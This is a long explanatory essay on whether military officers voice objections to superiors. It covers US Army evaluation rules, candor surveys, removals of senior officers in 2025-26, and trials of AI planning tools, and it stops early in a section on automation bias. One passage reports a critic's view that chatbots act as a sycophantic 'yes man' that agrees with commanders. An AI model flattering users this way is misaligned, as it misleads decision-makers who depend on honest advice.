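Some months after the logistics officer objects to the river crossing, the colonel evaluates her. His report will stay in her file, and officers who have never met her will read it when they decide whether she becomes a lieutenant colonel. If she expects an objection to lead to a worse report, she may keep it to herself, even if doctrine requires her to speak up. Many American officers do seem to expect this. It is much harder to establish whether they are right, because most researchers have studied officers' beliefs and behavior, and very few have studied who then gets promoted.

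### Who evaluates an officer

American Army officers normally receive an evaluation report every year. The rater, usually the officer's boss, judges performance, and the senior rater, usually the boss's boss, judges potential for higher rank. According to War on the Rocks, each ticks a box and writes a short narrative, and the Army limits how often they can tick the best box. A brigade's logistics officer is usually a major. The executive officer would typically judge her performance, and the colonel she contradicted would judge her potential. Her peers and her section have no part in the report.

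The rater chooses from "excels", "proficient", "capable" and "unsatisfactory", and the senior rater from "most qualified", "highly qualified", "qualified" and "not qualified". The National Guard explained these ratings in March 2013, before the Army introduced the new forms, and reported that both superiors would have to keep their top marks below 50 percent. Senior raters had worked under a similar limit since the late 1990s. The Army wanted to stop them from giving almost everyone the top mark, which left promotion boards with little useful information.

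The U.S. Army's *Evaluation Reporting System* (2025), the regulation that governs these reports, still includes the cap on raters, which applies separately to each grade up to lieutenant colonel. If a rater exceeds it, Army headquarters relabels the extra "excels" as "proficient" but still counts it against the rater's allowance. The rater's record carries over from one job to the next. Commanders also may not arrange for a more senior officer to protect a favoured group with high marks, which the Army calls pooling. The limit on a senior rater's top marks is tighter for most sergeants, at 24 percent.

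### Ten majors and four top marks

Suppose the colonel is senior rater to ten majors and has never evaluated majors before. He can give at most four top marks, because five would be exactly half, which is too many. The other six majors get "highly qualified" or worse, however good they are. If he evaluates ten majors again the next year, he can give at most nine top marks out of twenty across the two years, which leaves him five for the second year.

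Three of the ten may be so good that they clearly deserve top marks. That leaves the colonel with one more to give, and the logistics officer, the engineer and the intelligence officer are about equal. Even without wanting revenge on the logistics officer, he may give the mark to the engineer because he remembers the engineer as a little easier to work with. Such impressions often decide a choice between near equals.

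The cap also makes reprisal hard to detect. Since most majors must receive a lesser mark, a colonel who punishes the logistics officer for objecting leaves the same record as one who honestly preferred the engineer, and she may not be able to tell which happened. She could request a commander's inquiry or appeal the report, but she would need evidence, and "highly qualified" is a compliment on paper.

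Sometimes a lower mark has nothing to do with the officer being rated. Headquarters processes reports in the order they arrive, so a colonel near his limit on top marks has to send in some lower marks first to make room for another top one. The U.S. Army does not accept a mistake in that order as grounds for an appeal.

This does not mean the system is biased against objectors by design. A colonel grateful for the logistics officer's warning about fuel could give her the fourth mark for it. The cap makes his opinion of her matter more, but whether that encourages her to speak up depends on what she thinks he values.

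### What one lower mark does at a promotion board

A promotion board is a panel of more senior officers who read the candidates' files and score them. On each report they see the senior rater's mark and how it compares with the other marks that rater has given. They also see how many officers of the same grade the senior rater currently evaluates, so they can make allowances when, for example, a colonel rates only three majors.

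One "highly qualified" mark carries no fixed penalty. The Army tells its boards to judge the whole file and not to rely on any single report, and a strong narrative can partly make up for a weaker mark. Officers still care a great deal about single marks. The Army Board for Correction of Military Records' *Record of Proceedings* (2024) describes an officer who asked to have one mark raised from "highly qualified" to "most qualified" and to have the narrative rank him first of six staff officers and in the top 5 percent.

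The damage from a weak report depends mostly on how many candidates the board can choose. When it promotes most of them, one middling report among several good ones probably matters little. When it is filling a few command posts, many files are excellent, and a single mark can separate two of them. The job the report covers also matters. A major will have several senior raters before the next board, which dilutes each one's influence, but a poor report from the job the board considers most important is hard to offset.

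British officers have a similar reason for caution. An officer's immediate superior normally serves as first reporting officer, and that person's superior as second. They write the annual report, grade the officer's performance and recommend whether to promote. A board then compares the reports. The British have traditionally relied on these graded recommendations without an automatic cap like the American one, so a British brigade commander is under less pressure to mark down a good officer. But he can still lower a recommendation slightly and defend it as his professional judgment. The British guide's rule against sidelining people who challenge a superior would be hard to enforce in such a case.

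### How many officers keep quiet

The Army's own surveys suggest that candor was far from universal in the early 2010s. In a Center for Army Leadership survey of more than 16,800 leaders, published in May 2012, only about half thought their unit encouraged a frank and free flow of ideas. In an Army study of the profession published a month earlier, only about a quarter of respondents believed the Army encouraged candid opinions. Many junior officers in that study expected to be punished if a senior leader judged their opinions too candid.

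The two results differ partly because the survey questions were different. People with a reasonable commander may still think badly of the Army as a whole, perhaps because they have heard stories about other commanders. The answer about the unit is more relevant to a staff officer with doubts about a plan, and it is also more encouraging. But both surveys recorded impressions, and a lieutenant who expects punishment for bluntness may never have seen anybody punished for it. The surveys are also well over a decade old.

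The best-known research on this subject concerns false reports. In *Lying to Ourselves*, Wong and Gerras (2015) describe discussions with "scores" of officers: captains at two Army posts, majors at Fort Leavenworth, staff officers in the Pentagon, and former battalion and brigade commanders at the Army War College, where both worked. They began with mandatory training. A 2002 study had found that company commanders had to fit 297 days of required training into 256 available days, so some reports of full compliance had to be false.

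Most of the officers first denied ever giving a false report, but after about twenty minutes they usually began to offer examples. One captain described squads of nine soldiers in which the smartest took an online course nine times to get everyone a certificate. Another had reported for months that 90 percent of his vehicles were ready, though he knew they would break down if anyone told him to move them the next day. Officers who received these reports often knew the figures were wrong because they had once submitted similar ones themselves.

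The Army requires raters to counsel their officers within the first 30 days and then every quarter, and the officer, the rater and the senior rater all sign a form to confirm it. Wong and Gerras found that the quarterly sessions rarely took place and that people made up the dates. An evaluation meant to give a promotion board accurate information therefore often begins with a small falsehood that all three signers have agreed on.

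Some officers gave career reasons. One said that a company commander who truthfully reported 85 percent would look like a failure, because all the others had somehow reached 100. Another, speaking while the Army was shrinking, said that anyone who wanted to stay in had to "appease the person above you". These are the study's clearest statements that honesty can hurt a career, but they are only opinions. Wong and Gerras did not follow anyone's career to see whether an honest 85 percent led to a worse evaluation.

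The study also has limits as evidence about silence in planning. The officers were not a random sample, and the study doesn't count how many admitted what, so it can't show how common false reporting is. Filling in a form about training also differs from warning a colonel about a river. Several officers made that distinction themselves. They took care over reports of casualties and enemy contact, and one said he would be accurate if a commander was going to use the information. So an officer who invents counselling dates could still give the colonel honest fuel figures. Wong and Gerras argue that the danger is that each officer decides privately which reports matter, and different officers decide differently.

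*Closing the Candor Chasm* (Paolozzi, 2013) examines how candidly superiors evaluate their officers. Paolozzi, an Army colonel who had commanded an engineer battalion and then a brigade in Afghanistan, wrote from experience, without a survey. His "candor chasm" is the gap between what an evaluation says about an officer and how that officer performs. The extreme case is Major Nidal Hasan, the Army psychiatrist who carried out the Fort Hood shooting in 2009. His supervisors ranked him in the bottom quarter of his class, and one of them twice encouraged him to leave the Army, but his written evaluations praised him and he was promoted.

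The fault here lies with seniors who would not tell a subordinate, or a board, something unpleasant. This matters to the logistics officer because vague praise deprives her of information. If the colonel tells her she is doing splendidly and then marks her "highly qualified", she has to guess why. Paolozzi cites a 2013 Army briefing that found 80 percent of junior officers believed they were in the top half, which means at least three in eight of those officers were mistaken. Any of them who had recently argued with a superior could easily blame a disappointing mark on the argument, and would probably tell their friends so.

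More than half of the units under Paolozzi in Afghanistan came from the Army Reserve and the National Guard. He says generals and fellow commanders told him privately about gaps in those units' training but softened or dropped the criticism in public. He thinks respect for the reservists' patriotism made criticism of their units unacceptable. He also blames the Army's can-do culture, in which a commander who admits that a mission is going badly seems to be giving up. Fear of a bad report is therefore only one cause of silence, and a fairer evaluation form would not remove the others.

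In Britain, the closest regular evidence on this question comes from the armed forces' annual attitude survey, which covers bullying, discrimination and harassment. In recent years, about nine in ten of those who said they had experienced any of these made no formal complaint. Common reasons were doubt that anything would be done and fear for their careers. This shows that many service members consider it risky to accuse a colleague formally. A brigade planner who questions an assumption may be much less afraid, because doing so accuses nobody and needs no formal procedure.

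### Do frank officers lose promotions?

No study appears to have compared the careers of officers who objected with those of similar officers who kept quiet, a comparison also missing from Marshall's story. Such a study would be difficult because headquarters don't record most objections and because officers who object may differ from their colleagues in other ways, such as being unusually able or quarrelsome.

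Personality data are a more indirect clue. The Army War College, which prepares lieutenant colonels and colonels for senior posts, has given its students personality tests that include openness, a trait that covers curiosity and comfort with new ideas. The students scored lower on openness than Americans in general, and those the Army picked for brigade command scored lower still. Several of the college's commandants reported the second finding in briefings, and the institute that collected the data confirmed it. That finding came without scores, so the difference could be large or very small.

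The Army does not necessarily promote conformists. Less open people may be more likely to join an army and stay in it. They also tend to be productive, and productive officers get good reports. Openness is also different from candor, since a stubborn traditionalist can score low on openness and still be very blunt.

The finding is more relevant to the people who hear objections. If brigade commanders are on average less drawn to unfamiliar ideas, a staff officer who brings them one has to work harder. Intelligence doesn't solve this, because clever people tend to be better at finding reasons for what they already believe, but not reasons against it. When Glenn Cunningham studied intuition among senior commanders for a 2012 doctoral thesis, he found none who could give an example of their intuition being wrong.

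Statistical work on Army boards in the 2010s also suggested that promotion and command boards may have penalised officers who had greater conceptual ability than otherwise equivalent competitors. If so, the boards were missing or undervaluing an ability the Army says it wants. But conceptual ability is not the same as candor, since a brilliant officer may still keep quiet.

### Yingling's argument about who selects generals

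Paul Yingling, an Army lieutenant colonel who had served in Iraq, argued in "A Failure in Generalship" (*Armed Forces Journal*, May 2007) that American generals had failed in Vietnam and again in Iraq. He said they had not prepared their forces for the wars they had to fight and had not told civilian leaders frankly what those wars would require. He blamed the way the Army chose its generals, which he thought encouraged conformity.

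Yingling reasoned that superiors write an officer's reports and generals decide who becomes a general, while the views of peers and subordinates count for nothing. People tend to favour candidates who resemble them, so an ambitious officer does best by resembling the generals. Yingling thought it unreasonable to expect officers who had done this for 25 years to become independent thinkers. He wanted Congress to take a larger part in choosing generals, and to consider evaluations from subordinates and peers as well as superiors.

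Dennis Laich, a retired major general, and Charles Young, a retired lieutenant colonel, later argued, in Paolozzi's summary, that ratings from above and a rigid retirement system together force officers with contrary views to conform. Under the pension rules of the time, most officers who left before completing 20 years received no military pension. A major with 17 years' service who contradicted a general could therefore lose a pension as well as a promotion. Officers who joined from 2018 onwards can keep some retirement savings if they leave earlier, which reduces this pressure but does not remove it.

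Some replies to Yingling questioned his standing. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Major General Jeff Hammond gathered the captains at Fort Hood and told them that Yingling was not in a position to judge generals because he had never been one. This is a poor answer because, if only generals may judge generals, nobody outside the group can point out a fault that its members share, which was Yingling's worry.

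Other arguments for relying on superiors' ratings are stronger. Superiors usually know more than subordinates about what the next job requires, and soldiers may give low marks to a commander who rightly makes them train in the rain. Some conformity is also necessary, since an army whose officers all followed their own ideas could not carry out a plan. No single superior controls a career, because an officer collects reports from many people over 20 years and several board members vote on the file.

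The last of these points answers the charge of personal favouritism better than the charge of shared taste. An officer whose bluntness annoys one colonel may find that the next admires it, but if most colonels dislike bluntness a little, a blunt officer's reports will suffer slightly, and a board of generals who feel the same way won't correct the error. Yingling's evidence doesn't show that colonels and generals share this dislike. He inferred a defect in selection from the results of two wars, but generals can also perform badly because of poor education, bad policy or an unusually difficult enemy.

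Individual careers support both sides. Yingling became a colonel after publishing his attack, then retired early to teach school. H. R. McMaster had written a celebrated book accusing the Joint Chiefs of the 1960s of failing to give President Johnson honest advice about Vietnam. He missed selection for brigadier general in 2006 and 2007, despite his well-known success as a commander in Iraq. In 2008 a board under General David Petraeus selected him, and he eventually reached three stars. Nobody outside those boards knows why the first two passed him over. His case does suggest that different boards can judge the same record differently, as Yingling's theory would predict.

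### What changed when the Army asked subordinates

The Army has since tried part of what Yingling wanted. Until 2020 a board chose battalion commanders mainly by reading their files, often spending only a minute or two on each. Early that year the Army brought about 750 officers, mostly lieutenant colonels, to Fort Knox, Kentucky, for the first full run of what became the Command Assessment Program. Over several days they took fitness, writing and thinking tests, solved problems in groups and met a psychologist. A panel of senior officers then interviewed each officer from behind a screen, so neither side could recognise the other.

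The Army also surveyed each candidate's peers and subordinates. This corrected a weakness in its earlier feedback scheme, which let officers choose their own respondents and leave out anyone with a grievance. The earlier scheme also required officers to confirm on their evaluation reports that they had started a round of feedback within the past three years, and Wong and Gerras found that many treated this as one more formality. But Paolozzi, who began as a sceptic, said the scheme had given him franker comments than he would have expected in counselling or on an evaluation.

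Everett Spain, a West Point professor who helped design the new assessment, reported that about a third of the officers selected for battalion command in its first year would have missed out under the old method. This shows that the files had left out information the Army considered important once it had it. Spain's figure doesn't measure whether the newly successful officers were more candid than the ones they displaced, or whether they went on to command better.

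The survey would help someone like the logistics officer only indirectly. It can reveal a commander who humiliates people for bringing bad news, since those people get to answer it, and it may keep such officers out of command. If it works, more of the colonels she serves under will be willing to listen. But it is used only to choose commanders and fill a few other senior posts. It doesn't change how her own annual report is written, and the colonel and the executive officer still write that without asking her section.

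The program is also vulnerable to pressure from above. In December 2024 the Army relieved a four-star general after its inspector general investigated his attempts to help a lieutenant colonel whom the assessors had found unready for command. Christine Wormuth, then the Army secretary, made the program permanent in January 2025, but a later secretary could reverse her decision.

### Removals and blocked promotions in 2025 and 2026

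For the most senior officers, annual reports matter much less than the confidence of civilian leaders. Presidents and defense secretaries have a different relationship with generals than a colonel has with a staff, and they may remove generals without giving a reason. Since early 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has used this power unusually often, and some officers say he has used it against people who questioned him.

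In February 2026 Jennifer Griffin of Fox News reported that Pete Hegseth had ordered the removal of Colonel Dave Butler, the Army's chief of public affairs, according to Mediaite's *Fox's Jen Griffin Reports Pete Hegseth Ordered Sudden Firing*. Butler was one of 34 officers whom an Army board had selected for promotion. Hegseth had held up the whole list for nearly four months, reportedly because he objected to four or five of the names and could not legally remove them. Butler had offered to withdraw if that would allow the other promotions to proceed. Griffin wrote that a series of unexplained firings had produced "fear, uncertainty and an unwillingness to speak up" among senior leaders.

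Her report does not say that Butler lost his job for being candid. The Washington Post found the reasons unclear but suggested that an important one may have been his earlier work as spokesman for General Mark Milley, whom Hegseth and President Trump had often attacked.

By early June 2026 Hegseth had removed more than two dozen senior officers, according to The Daily Beast, which drew on CNN interviews with 15 current and former Pentagon officials. General Randy George, the Army's chief of staff, was one of the officers removed. On 1 April, during the war with Iran, George asked Hegseth for a meeting to ease the tension between them. The next day he learned in a short telephone call that he had been removed. According to later reports, Hegseth's team suspected him of leaking to the press. One official said that nobody in the department trusted anyone enough to delegate, so each decision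 became a special case. Sean Parnell, the chief Pentagon spokesman, dismissed CNN's sources as "outsiders with a clear political agenda" and said that every successful organization changes its leaders.

The July count was higher, though it covered more kinds of treatment. By then Hegseth had fired or sidelined nearly three dozen generals and admirals and blocked promotions for 40 colonels and Navy captains selected for their first star, according to The Daily Beast's account of reporting by MS NOW. Two former officers told MS NOW they had been forced to retire early after questioning command decisions. They would not give their names because they feared the Pentagon would go after their pensions.

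Joel Valdez, the acting press secretary, replied that no general or admiral had been fired for raising concerns about any issue. He called the charge "completely false" and challenged the accusers to put their names to it. His denial covers only firings of generals and admirals, not blocked promotions or early retirements among colonels, and people who fear for their pensions have a reason to stay anonymous. But outsiders can't check an anonymous account, and an officer who lost a job for poor performance might sincerely believe that candor was the cause.

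Several motives other than a dislike of frank advice could explain many of the cases, though critics may find them worse. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered cuts to the number of generals and admirals. According to The Daily Beast, those he has targeted include women, members of ethnic minorities, military lawyers, and officers connected with events he thinks the military handled badly. The public evidence that he punishes candor itself consists mainly of the two former officers' statements and the impressions of people around them.

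However, the removals could intimidate officers whether or not Hegseth meant them to. When a respected general is removed without an explanation, other officers supply their own, and the cautious ones will assume that it could apply to them. The colonel at the river holds the rank at which the 40 blocked promotions would have taken effect. He might reasonably decide to send fewer unwelcome reports upwards, even if he still wants to hear them from his own staff. But in August 2026, after most of these removals, four of the country's most senior officers still put their nonconcurrence with one of Hegseth's orders in writing.

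## How do commanders use and endorse AI tools in planning?

So far the logistics officer has argued against a plan that people wrote. By late 2026, software could have drafted much of it, and the defense secretary and several generals had urged officers to use such software. Most public evidence about planning with these tools comes from exercises and classrooms, and the people who ran the trials reported much of it themselves.

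### A brigade plans with AI at Fort Polk

In the most detailed account, three captains on the staff of the 3rd Mobile Brigade, 101st Airborne Division, described for the Modern War Institute how the brigade used several AI tools during an exercise at the Joint Readiness Training Center at Fort Polk, Louisiana. The staff wrote three complete operations orders in roughly 23 hours each. The Army wants a headquarters to use no more than a third of the available time and leave the rest to its subordinate units, so 23 hours suits an operation that begins about three days after the order arrives from above.

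The captains found the tools most useful for five jobs:

- Reading the division's order. A tool listed the tasks, limits, command relationships and deadlines in it, and the brigade sent its battalions a full warning order within an hour.
- Drafting the mission analysis. Another tool pulled the relevant facts out of the documents and arranged them. Officers checked the essential tasks and judged the assumptions and risks themselves.
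- Turning speech into an order. In the twelfth hour the lead plans officer stood at a map with a headset and talked through a defensive operation for twenty minutes, while the intelligence and fire support officers added details. Thirty minutes later the staff had a first draft of the brigade's order in the Army's format.
- Keeping documents consistent. Once the staff had settled the concept, a tool drafted warning orders, timelines and charts of which unit does what when.
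- Questioning the plan. The executive officer had a tool generate awkward questions, such as what happens to the artillery plan if the main attack breaks through half an hour early, and took them to a staff meeting.

The drafts contained dangerous errors, including wrong unit names, inverted phase lines (the lines on a map that mark stages of an operation), and boundaries or other control measures that weren't in the division's order. Some travel times were off by 30 to 60 minutes, which at the river could decide whether fuel arrives before the lead battalion runs out. The captains say the section chiefs caught these mistakes because they refused to treat AI output as already checked. The captains don't say how many errors there were, and they can't know how many the chiefs missed.

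The captains value the speed mainly because it gave the commander and staff time to think. If they are right, it could also give officers more time to raise doubts. But the captains helped introduce the tools they are judging. They say the brigade planned much faster than most brigades do at the training center and that extraction by software was less error-prone than scanning by hand, but they give no figures for either comparison. They also don't report how well the three plans worked.

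Drafting from speech may remove the planners' uncertainty, a problem the captains don't discuss. A plans officer might say "I think we can get the fuel across by noon", and the formatted order might state that the fuel crosses by noon, because doctrinal prose rarely expresses doubt. The captains believe the tool preserved what the planners meant, and it may have.

The exercise also took place under easier conditions than the tools would face in a war. The brigade worked on unclassified systems with a good connection that no enemy was trying to cut. The captains want staffs to practise planning without the software as well.

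### Who writes the courses of action?

The brigade's plans officer worked out courses of action at the map with the commander and the operations officer, rather than asking AI for them. The captains call this the most important finding of the exercise. They think the division of labour was correct because deciding where to concentrate force and how much risk to accept is the commander's job. They want every brigade to write such limits on AI use into its procedures before an operation puts those limits under pressure.

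Their proposed rule would prohibit AI from writing the commander's intent or choosing the decisive operation "without explicit human validation". A tired staff could meet that condition by having somebody read the paragraph and approve it.

The brigade's commander, Colonel Ryan Bell, gave a more practical reason for keeping AI out of this step. He said in Breaking Defense's *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning* (2026) that language models are not good at developing courses of action because they "don't really understand three-dimensional space". Bell's reason would no longer apply if a model learned to handle terrain well, but the captains' reason would. For now, his remark helps his staff, because an officer who distrusts a machine-written course of action can be fairly sure that the colonel does too.

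Other parts of the Army are working on this step. From 17 to 29 July 2026, Army researchers took a system called COA-GPT to a large experiment at Fort Irwin, California. According to the U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning*, the system lets leaders generate and compare options, and its program manager says the aim is not to replace soldiers. This is the developers' own description of an experiment. Bell's staff started from a map, whereas a staff with such a tool would start from options that software had written.

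### A language model plays the corps headquarters

At the Command and General Staff College in Kansas, which trains mid-career officers, a language model stood in for a higher headquarters during an exercise. For two weeks in the 2025 school year, 61 students acted as the staff of the 25th Infantry Division, which needed a steady flow of information from a corps, the next headquarters up. Thad Weist, a retired lieutenant colonel who teaches at the college, explains in Small Wars Journal's *AI as a Higher Headquarters* (2026) that the corps was being played by a single officer from the medical service, who had little experience of targeting or planning intelligence collection.

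The faculty loaded doctrine manuals, the corps order and the division's briefing slides into Vantage, an Army data platform. The model then generated the reports a corps would send down, including updates on the enemy, strike damage and the progress of neighbouring divisions. When the faculty simulated a neighbouring division falling 12 hours behind, the model produced two new intelligence questions about the gap that might open between the two units.

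Weist was impressed that one officer could now issue guidance in fields he didn't know, and that intelligence and executive summaries, which used to run to three pages at most, now averaged 20. By the third day, after the faculty had fed earlier summaries back into the system, it was projecting the enemy's movements five days ahead.

Some of these gains are doubtful. A division staff has to read the 20 pages before it can use them, and Weist himself warns of products that are "voluminous but shallow". Feeding summaries back into the model also means that a fabricated detail in Monday's summary can be treated as evidence on Wednesday. This does little harm in an exercise, where the enemy is fictional.

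The longer summaries included updates to the commander's intent, so the students practised following a purpose that software had at least partly written. Weist doesn't report whether any student questioned it, but he warns that staffs short of time may show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it.

*US Army Command and General Staff College leads AI integration* (Hauck, 2026) shows student groups meeting on 12 November 2025 to discuss and validate AI output on how the enemy would react. According to a Small Wars Journal article (2026) about a war game at the college that month, AI increased the students' output and led novice planners to apply doctrine more deeply.

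### Failures at the Army War College

The Army War College reported more problems when it experimented with staff officers from the theater army for North America, the headquarters responsible for Army forces across that region. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) reports three failures. The models could not calculate reliably, because a language model on its own generates likely text rather than working out sums. They lacked real geospatial reasoning, which planners need for distances, routes and terrain. They also had no reliable memory beyond the context window, the limited amount of text a model can use at once.

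A second War College account, *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fight*, describes a week-long secret-level war game in late May 2025 that used Donovan, a commercial AI system. It also lists calculation and geography as problems, but its third complaint is that procurement rules made it hard for the vendor to fix the faults the players found.

Fuel planning consists largely of sums and distances, so a logistics officer should worry most about these faults. But they are not a reliable guide to the tools of late 2026. In a July 2025 game, Donovan ran on GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, and newer systems can pass calculations to ordinary software. Wilcox and Metcalf accept that the technology has already advanced. Bell's complaint a year later suggests that geography was still a problem.

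The best-known part of their evidence is the game of 18 July 2025, in which students on a theater army staff course played a Pacific scenario. The organizers had discouraged one team from using Donovan at the outset, and the team asked Donovan for solutions as soon as it could. The resulting plan looked sound but ignored resource limits. The players noticed this thirty minutes into the game, yet one of them still defended the plan, saying, "The machine said it was okay." The team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

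Wilcox and Metcalf call this evidence anecdotal, and the remark could have been an excuse or half a joke. The speaker was a member of the team, not its commander, and the article mentions no superior who had backed the plan. The remark suggests that a recommendation can have some authority before anyone with rank supports it.

Wilcox and Metcalf conclude from a 1 July exercise about a Chinese cyber-attack that generative AI can't reason about situations without precedent. The students' policy proposals left out Taiwan, Donovan didn't prompt them to consider it, and the lead facilitator noticed the omission. Their conclusion seems too strong, because people have written a great deal about Taiwan, the scenario didn't mention it, and the students missed it too. A fairer reading is that the students needed somebody to ask what was missing, and the software didn't do that unprompted. The executive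 officer at Fort Polk got better results by asking for questions.

They advise thinking about a problem before entering it into the software, and making models fail in training so that planners see how it happens. The brigade at Fort Polk had done the first when it built its courses of action by hand.

### Uses outside exercises

The clearest public example of operational use is at Army Cyber Command. MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026) reports a talk on 12 October by the command's head, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank. Since April, his command has been developing AI agents (programs that carry out a series of steps with some independence) to help secure, defend and attack networks. He said people still check all the agents' work, and the command decides week by week what the agents may do alone.

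Captain Ryan Hetrick, who leads the Pentagon's GenAI Task Force, said on 6 November 2026 that an agent his team built with soldiers of the 101st Airborne had cut a cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15 (MeriTalk, *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*). The figure comes from the agent's builders and doesn't measure accuracy.

Neither example involves a commander choosing among AI-generated courses of action in a real operation. That may have happened on classified systems, but no public account seems to describe it.

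### "I want YOU to use AI"

A staff officer can encounter endorsement of AI in the department's policy, in senior officers' public statements, and in what her own commander says in a meeting. The policy became highly visible on 9 December 2025, when the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a website that gives its workforce access to commercial language models, at first only Google's Gemini. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) described the aim as an "AI-first" workforce in its announcement, *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025).

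Lopez (2025) reports in *Hegseth introduces department to new AI tool* that when the tool launched, a pop-up reading "I want YOU to use AI" appeared on employees' screens, and some suspected a cybersecurity test. A poster at the Pentagon told employees that they were "highly encouraged" to use the tool. Hegseth went further, saying he expected every member of the department to work AI into their routine immediately and use it every day, and he called it a "teammate".

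Service members may read "encouraged" and "expected" quite differently. In DefenseScoop's *The era of GenAI.mil is here*, a senior Army official says earlier AI tools had felt more optional than GenAI.mil. A senior enlisted Air Force leader complained that it had been "shoved into our face" with no training. But he didn't feel forced to use it, and he had decided not to until someone told him exactly what it was for.

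Others liked it. An infantry corporal had written entire standard operating procedures with its help and received a lot of praise for them. But he would not like to see officers let AI make their decisions, because he saw human judgment as part of what would get him home to his wife and child. A reservist got acceptable 60-day training plans, though they lacked doctrinal terms and contained some "AI slop". One defense official said people were furious that the site could do less than an older military chatbot that the department was retiring. Most of the interviewees were anonymous, and there were too few to show which view was more common.

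Use of GenAI.mil grew quickly. Within two months five of the six services had made it their main AI platform, and it had more than a million users, according to DefenseScoop's *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil*. In June 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said that one and a half million people were using AI "every day", up from 80,000 users in December. DefenseScoop (2026) more cautiously described the same number as people now using the platform. ChatGPT and Grok joined Gemini on the site at the end of August, according to Lopez's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*. By late September an official claimed more than 2 million users in one week, according to Graham's *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (2026). All these figures come from the department that promotes the site, and they don't separate planners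 drafting orders from sergeants polishing award citations.

The Pentagon put less effort into teaching people when to distrust the tools. Its Responsible AI Division, which helps manage education on the department's AI guidelines, had filled three of its 10 posts by February 2026. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, also found 29 of the department's 64 planned efforts on responsible AI incomplete in April, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026).

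The auditors also surveyed officials from 10 AI projects. Officials from three of them didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The projects included target recognition and surveillance as well as tools for tactical decisions, so the survey is only indirect evidence about planning software.

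In November 2026 the Pentagon renamed its AI office the Superintelligence Office, according to UA.News' *Pentagon renames AI office the Superintelligence Office*. President Trump had told federal agencies in September to say "super intelligence" because "artificial" made the technology sound unreal. Technologists usually use the word for hypothetical systems that surpass human intelligence. The office's mission stayed the same, but a major who doubts an AI tool's fuel estimate may now have to contradict a system that her own department calls superintelligent.

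### Generals who say they rely on it

Major General William "Hank" Taylor, then acting commander of the Eighth Army in South Korea, made the most quoted statement about relying on AI when he told reporters in October 2025, "Chat and I are really close lately." DefenseScoop's *Eighth Army commander eyes generative AI to inform how he leads* reports that his command was regularly using AI to predict supply needs, and that he hoped to use it more for intelligence. He also said he was trying to build models to help himself and his soldiers make individual decisions, including personal ones that affect a unit's readiness.

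His headquarters soon narrowed his statement, saying in The Blaze's *US Army says it is not replacing 'human decision-making' with AI* that Taylor used no AI tools for personnel, operational or command decisions and had been speaking only of learning and exploration. The two statements can both be true if the chatbot helped him think about how people make decisions without telling him what to decide. But a staff member who had heard only the first might hesitate to call a chatbot's supply forecast wrong.

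Crispin Burke, a retired Army helicopter pilot, took Taylor's remark as a warning. In Small Wars Journal's *GenAI.mil* (2026), he argues that senior leaders are lonely, hear less honesty as they rise in rank, and now have a "yes man" on call at all hours. The "yes man" is a chatbot, since language models tend to agree with their users, a tendency called sycophancy. This is Burke's opinion, and he gives no data on how generals use chatbots. If he is right, commanders may endorse recommendations that partly repeat what they told the software they wanted.

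Eubank endorsed AI more broadly, saying, "I think we should all just embrace it." He said this at the same event where he described his command's human checks, so a commander can be both enthusiastic and cautious about AI. Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, said on the same panel that the Army couldn't shy away from the technology "because of potential fears". An officer who objects to a specific output could reasonably worry about sounding merely fearful.

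The Army's doctrine writers were less enthusiastic, although their directorate was training them in early 2026 to use AI immediately. One of them, Lieutenant Colonel Scott McMahan, suggested treating it like a "resourceful and motivated young officer" who may not know everything, according to DefenseScoop's *Army says it's using AI to help produce doctrine*. One tool relied on an outdated manual for a test on doctrine, and the user noticed only because they were an expert on the subject. McMahan's comparison is more helpful than Hegseth's "teammate" to someone who wants to object, because colonels expect young officers to make mistakes and correcting one isn't considered disloyal.

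### A remark in the planning meeting

Unlike a poster or a speech, a commander's remark in a meeting can endorse a particular answer. Suppose the brigade's software ranks the upstream crossing first, and the colonel says, "That looks right to me." He has endorsed the ranking in front of officers whose potential he will judge, though he hasn't yet made a decision.

Nobody seems to have published a real case of such a remark and what the staff did next. Wilcox and Metcalf open their article with an invented crisis in which a fire support officer reminds the lieutenant colonel on duty that the system was almost always right in training. There, as in the July war game, the pressure to trust the machine comes from a junior person. The lack of real cases is not surprising, since headquarters rarely publish what people say in their meetings, and captains who write about their own brigade have little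 reason to describe their colonel's mistakes.

Leaders can also endorse software by how they organize work. In From the Green Notebook's *My Commander Is Available 24/7*, an officer describes pushing a staff to do all its mission analysis and course of action development in Maven Smart System, a shared map and data tool, during a command post exercise. The officer says working without slides saved hours. The officer endorsed the tool as a place to work without endorsing a particular plan, so anyone could still have argued for a different route on the same map.

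Spoken remarks are often less clear. When the colonel says "That looks right to me," he could mean that the table is well laid out, that the ranking seems plausible, or that he has made up his mind. If he only means the layout but the logistics officer thinks he has decided, she may not mention her fuel figures, and he won't know she had them.

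## Do people contradict an AI recommendation that their superior supports?

The colonel has said "That looks right to me" about the software's ranking, which puts the upstream crossing first, but the logistics officer expects the lead battalion to run out of fuel. To object, she has to see that the software is wrong, keep believing it after the colonel has approved the software's answer, and tell him so. The evidence on whether people reject bad machine advice is fairly good, and some of it comes from soldiers. Evidence on whether people stay silent in front of superiors comes mostly from hospitals and student groups, and little is known about how people respond when a boss approves an algorithm's advice.

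### Overriding a machine that is wrong

Automation bias can lead people to act on a wrong output, or to fail to act because the machine gave no warning. Most experiments measure only the first kind of error. The second is harder to study. A staff makes it if the software's fuel table leaves out the return journey and nobody asks about it.

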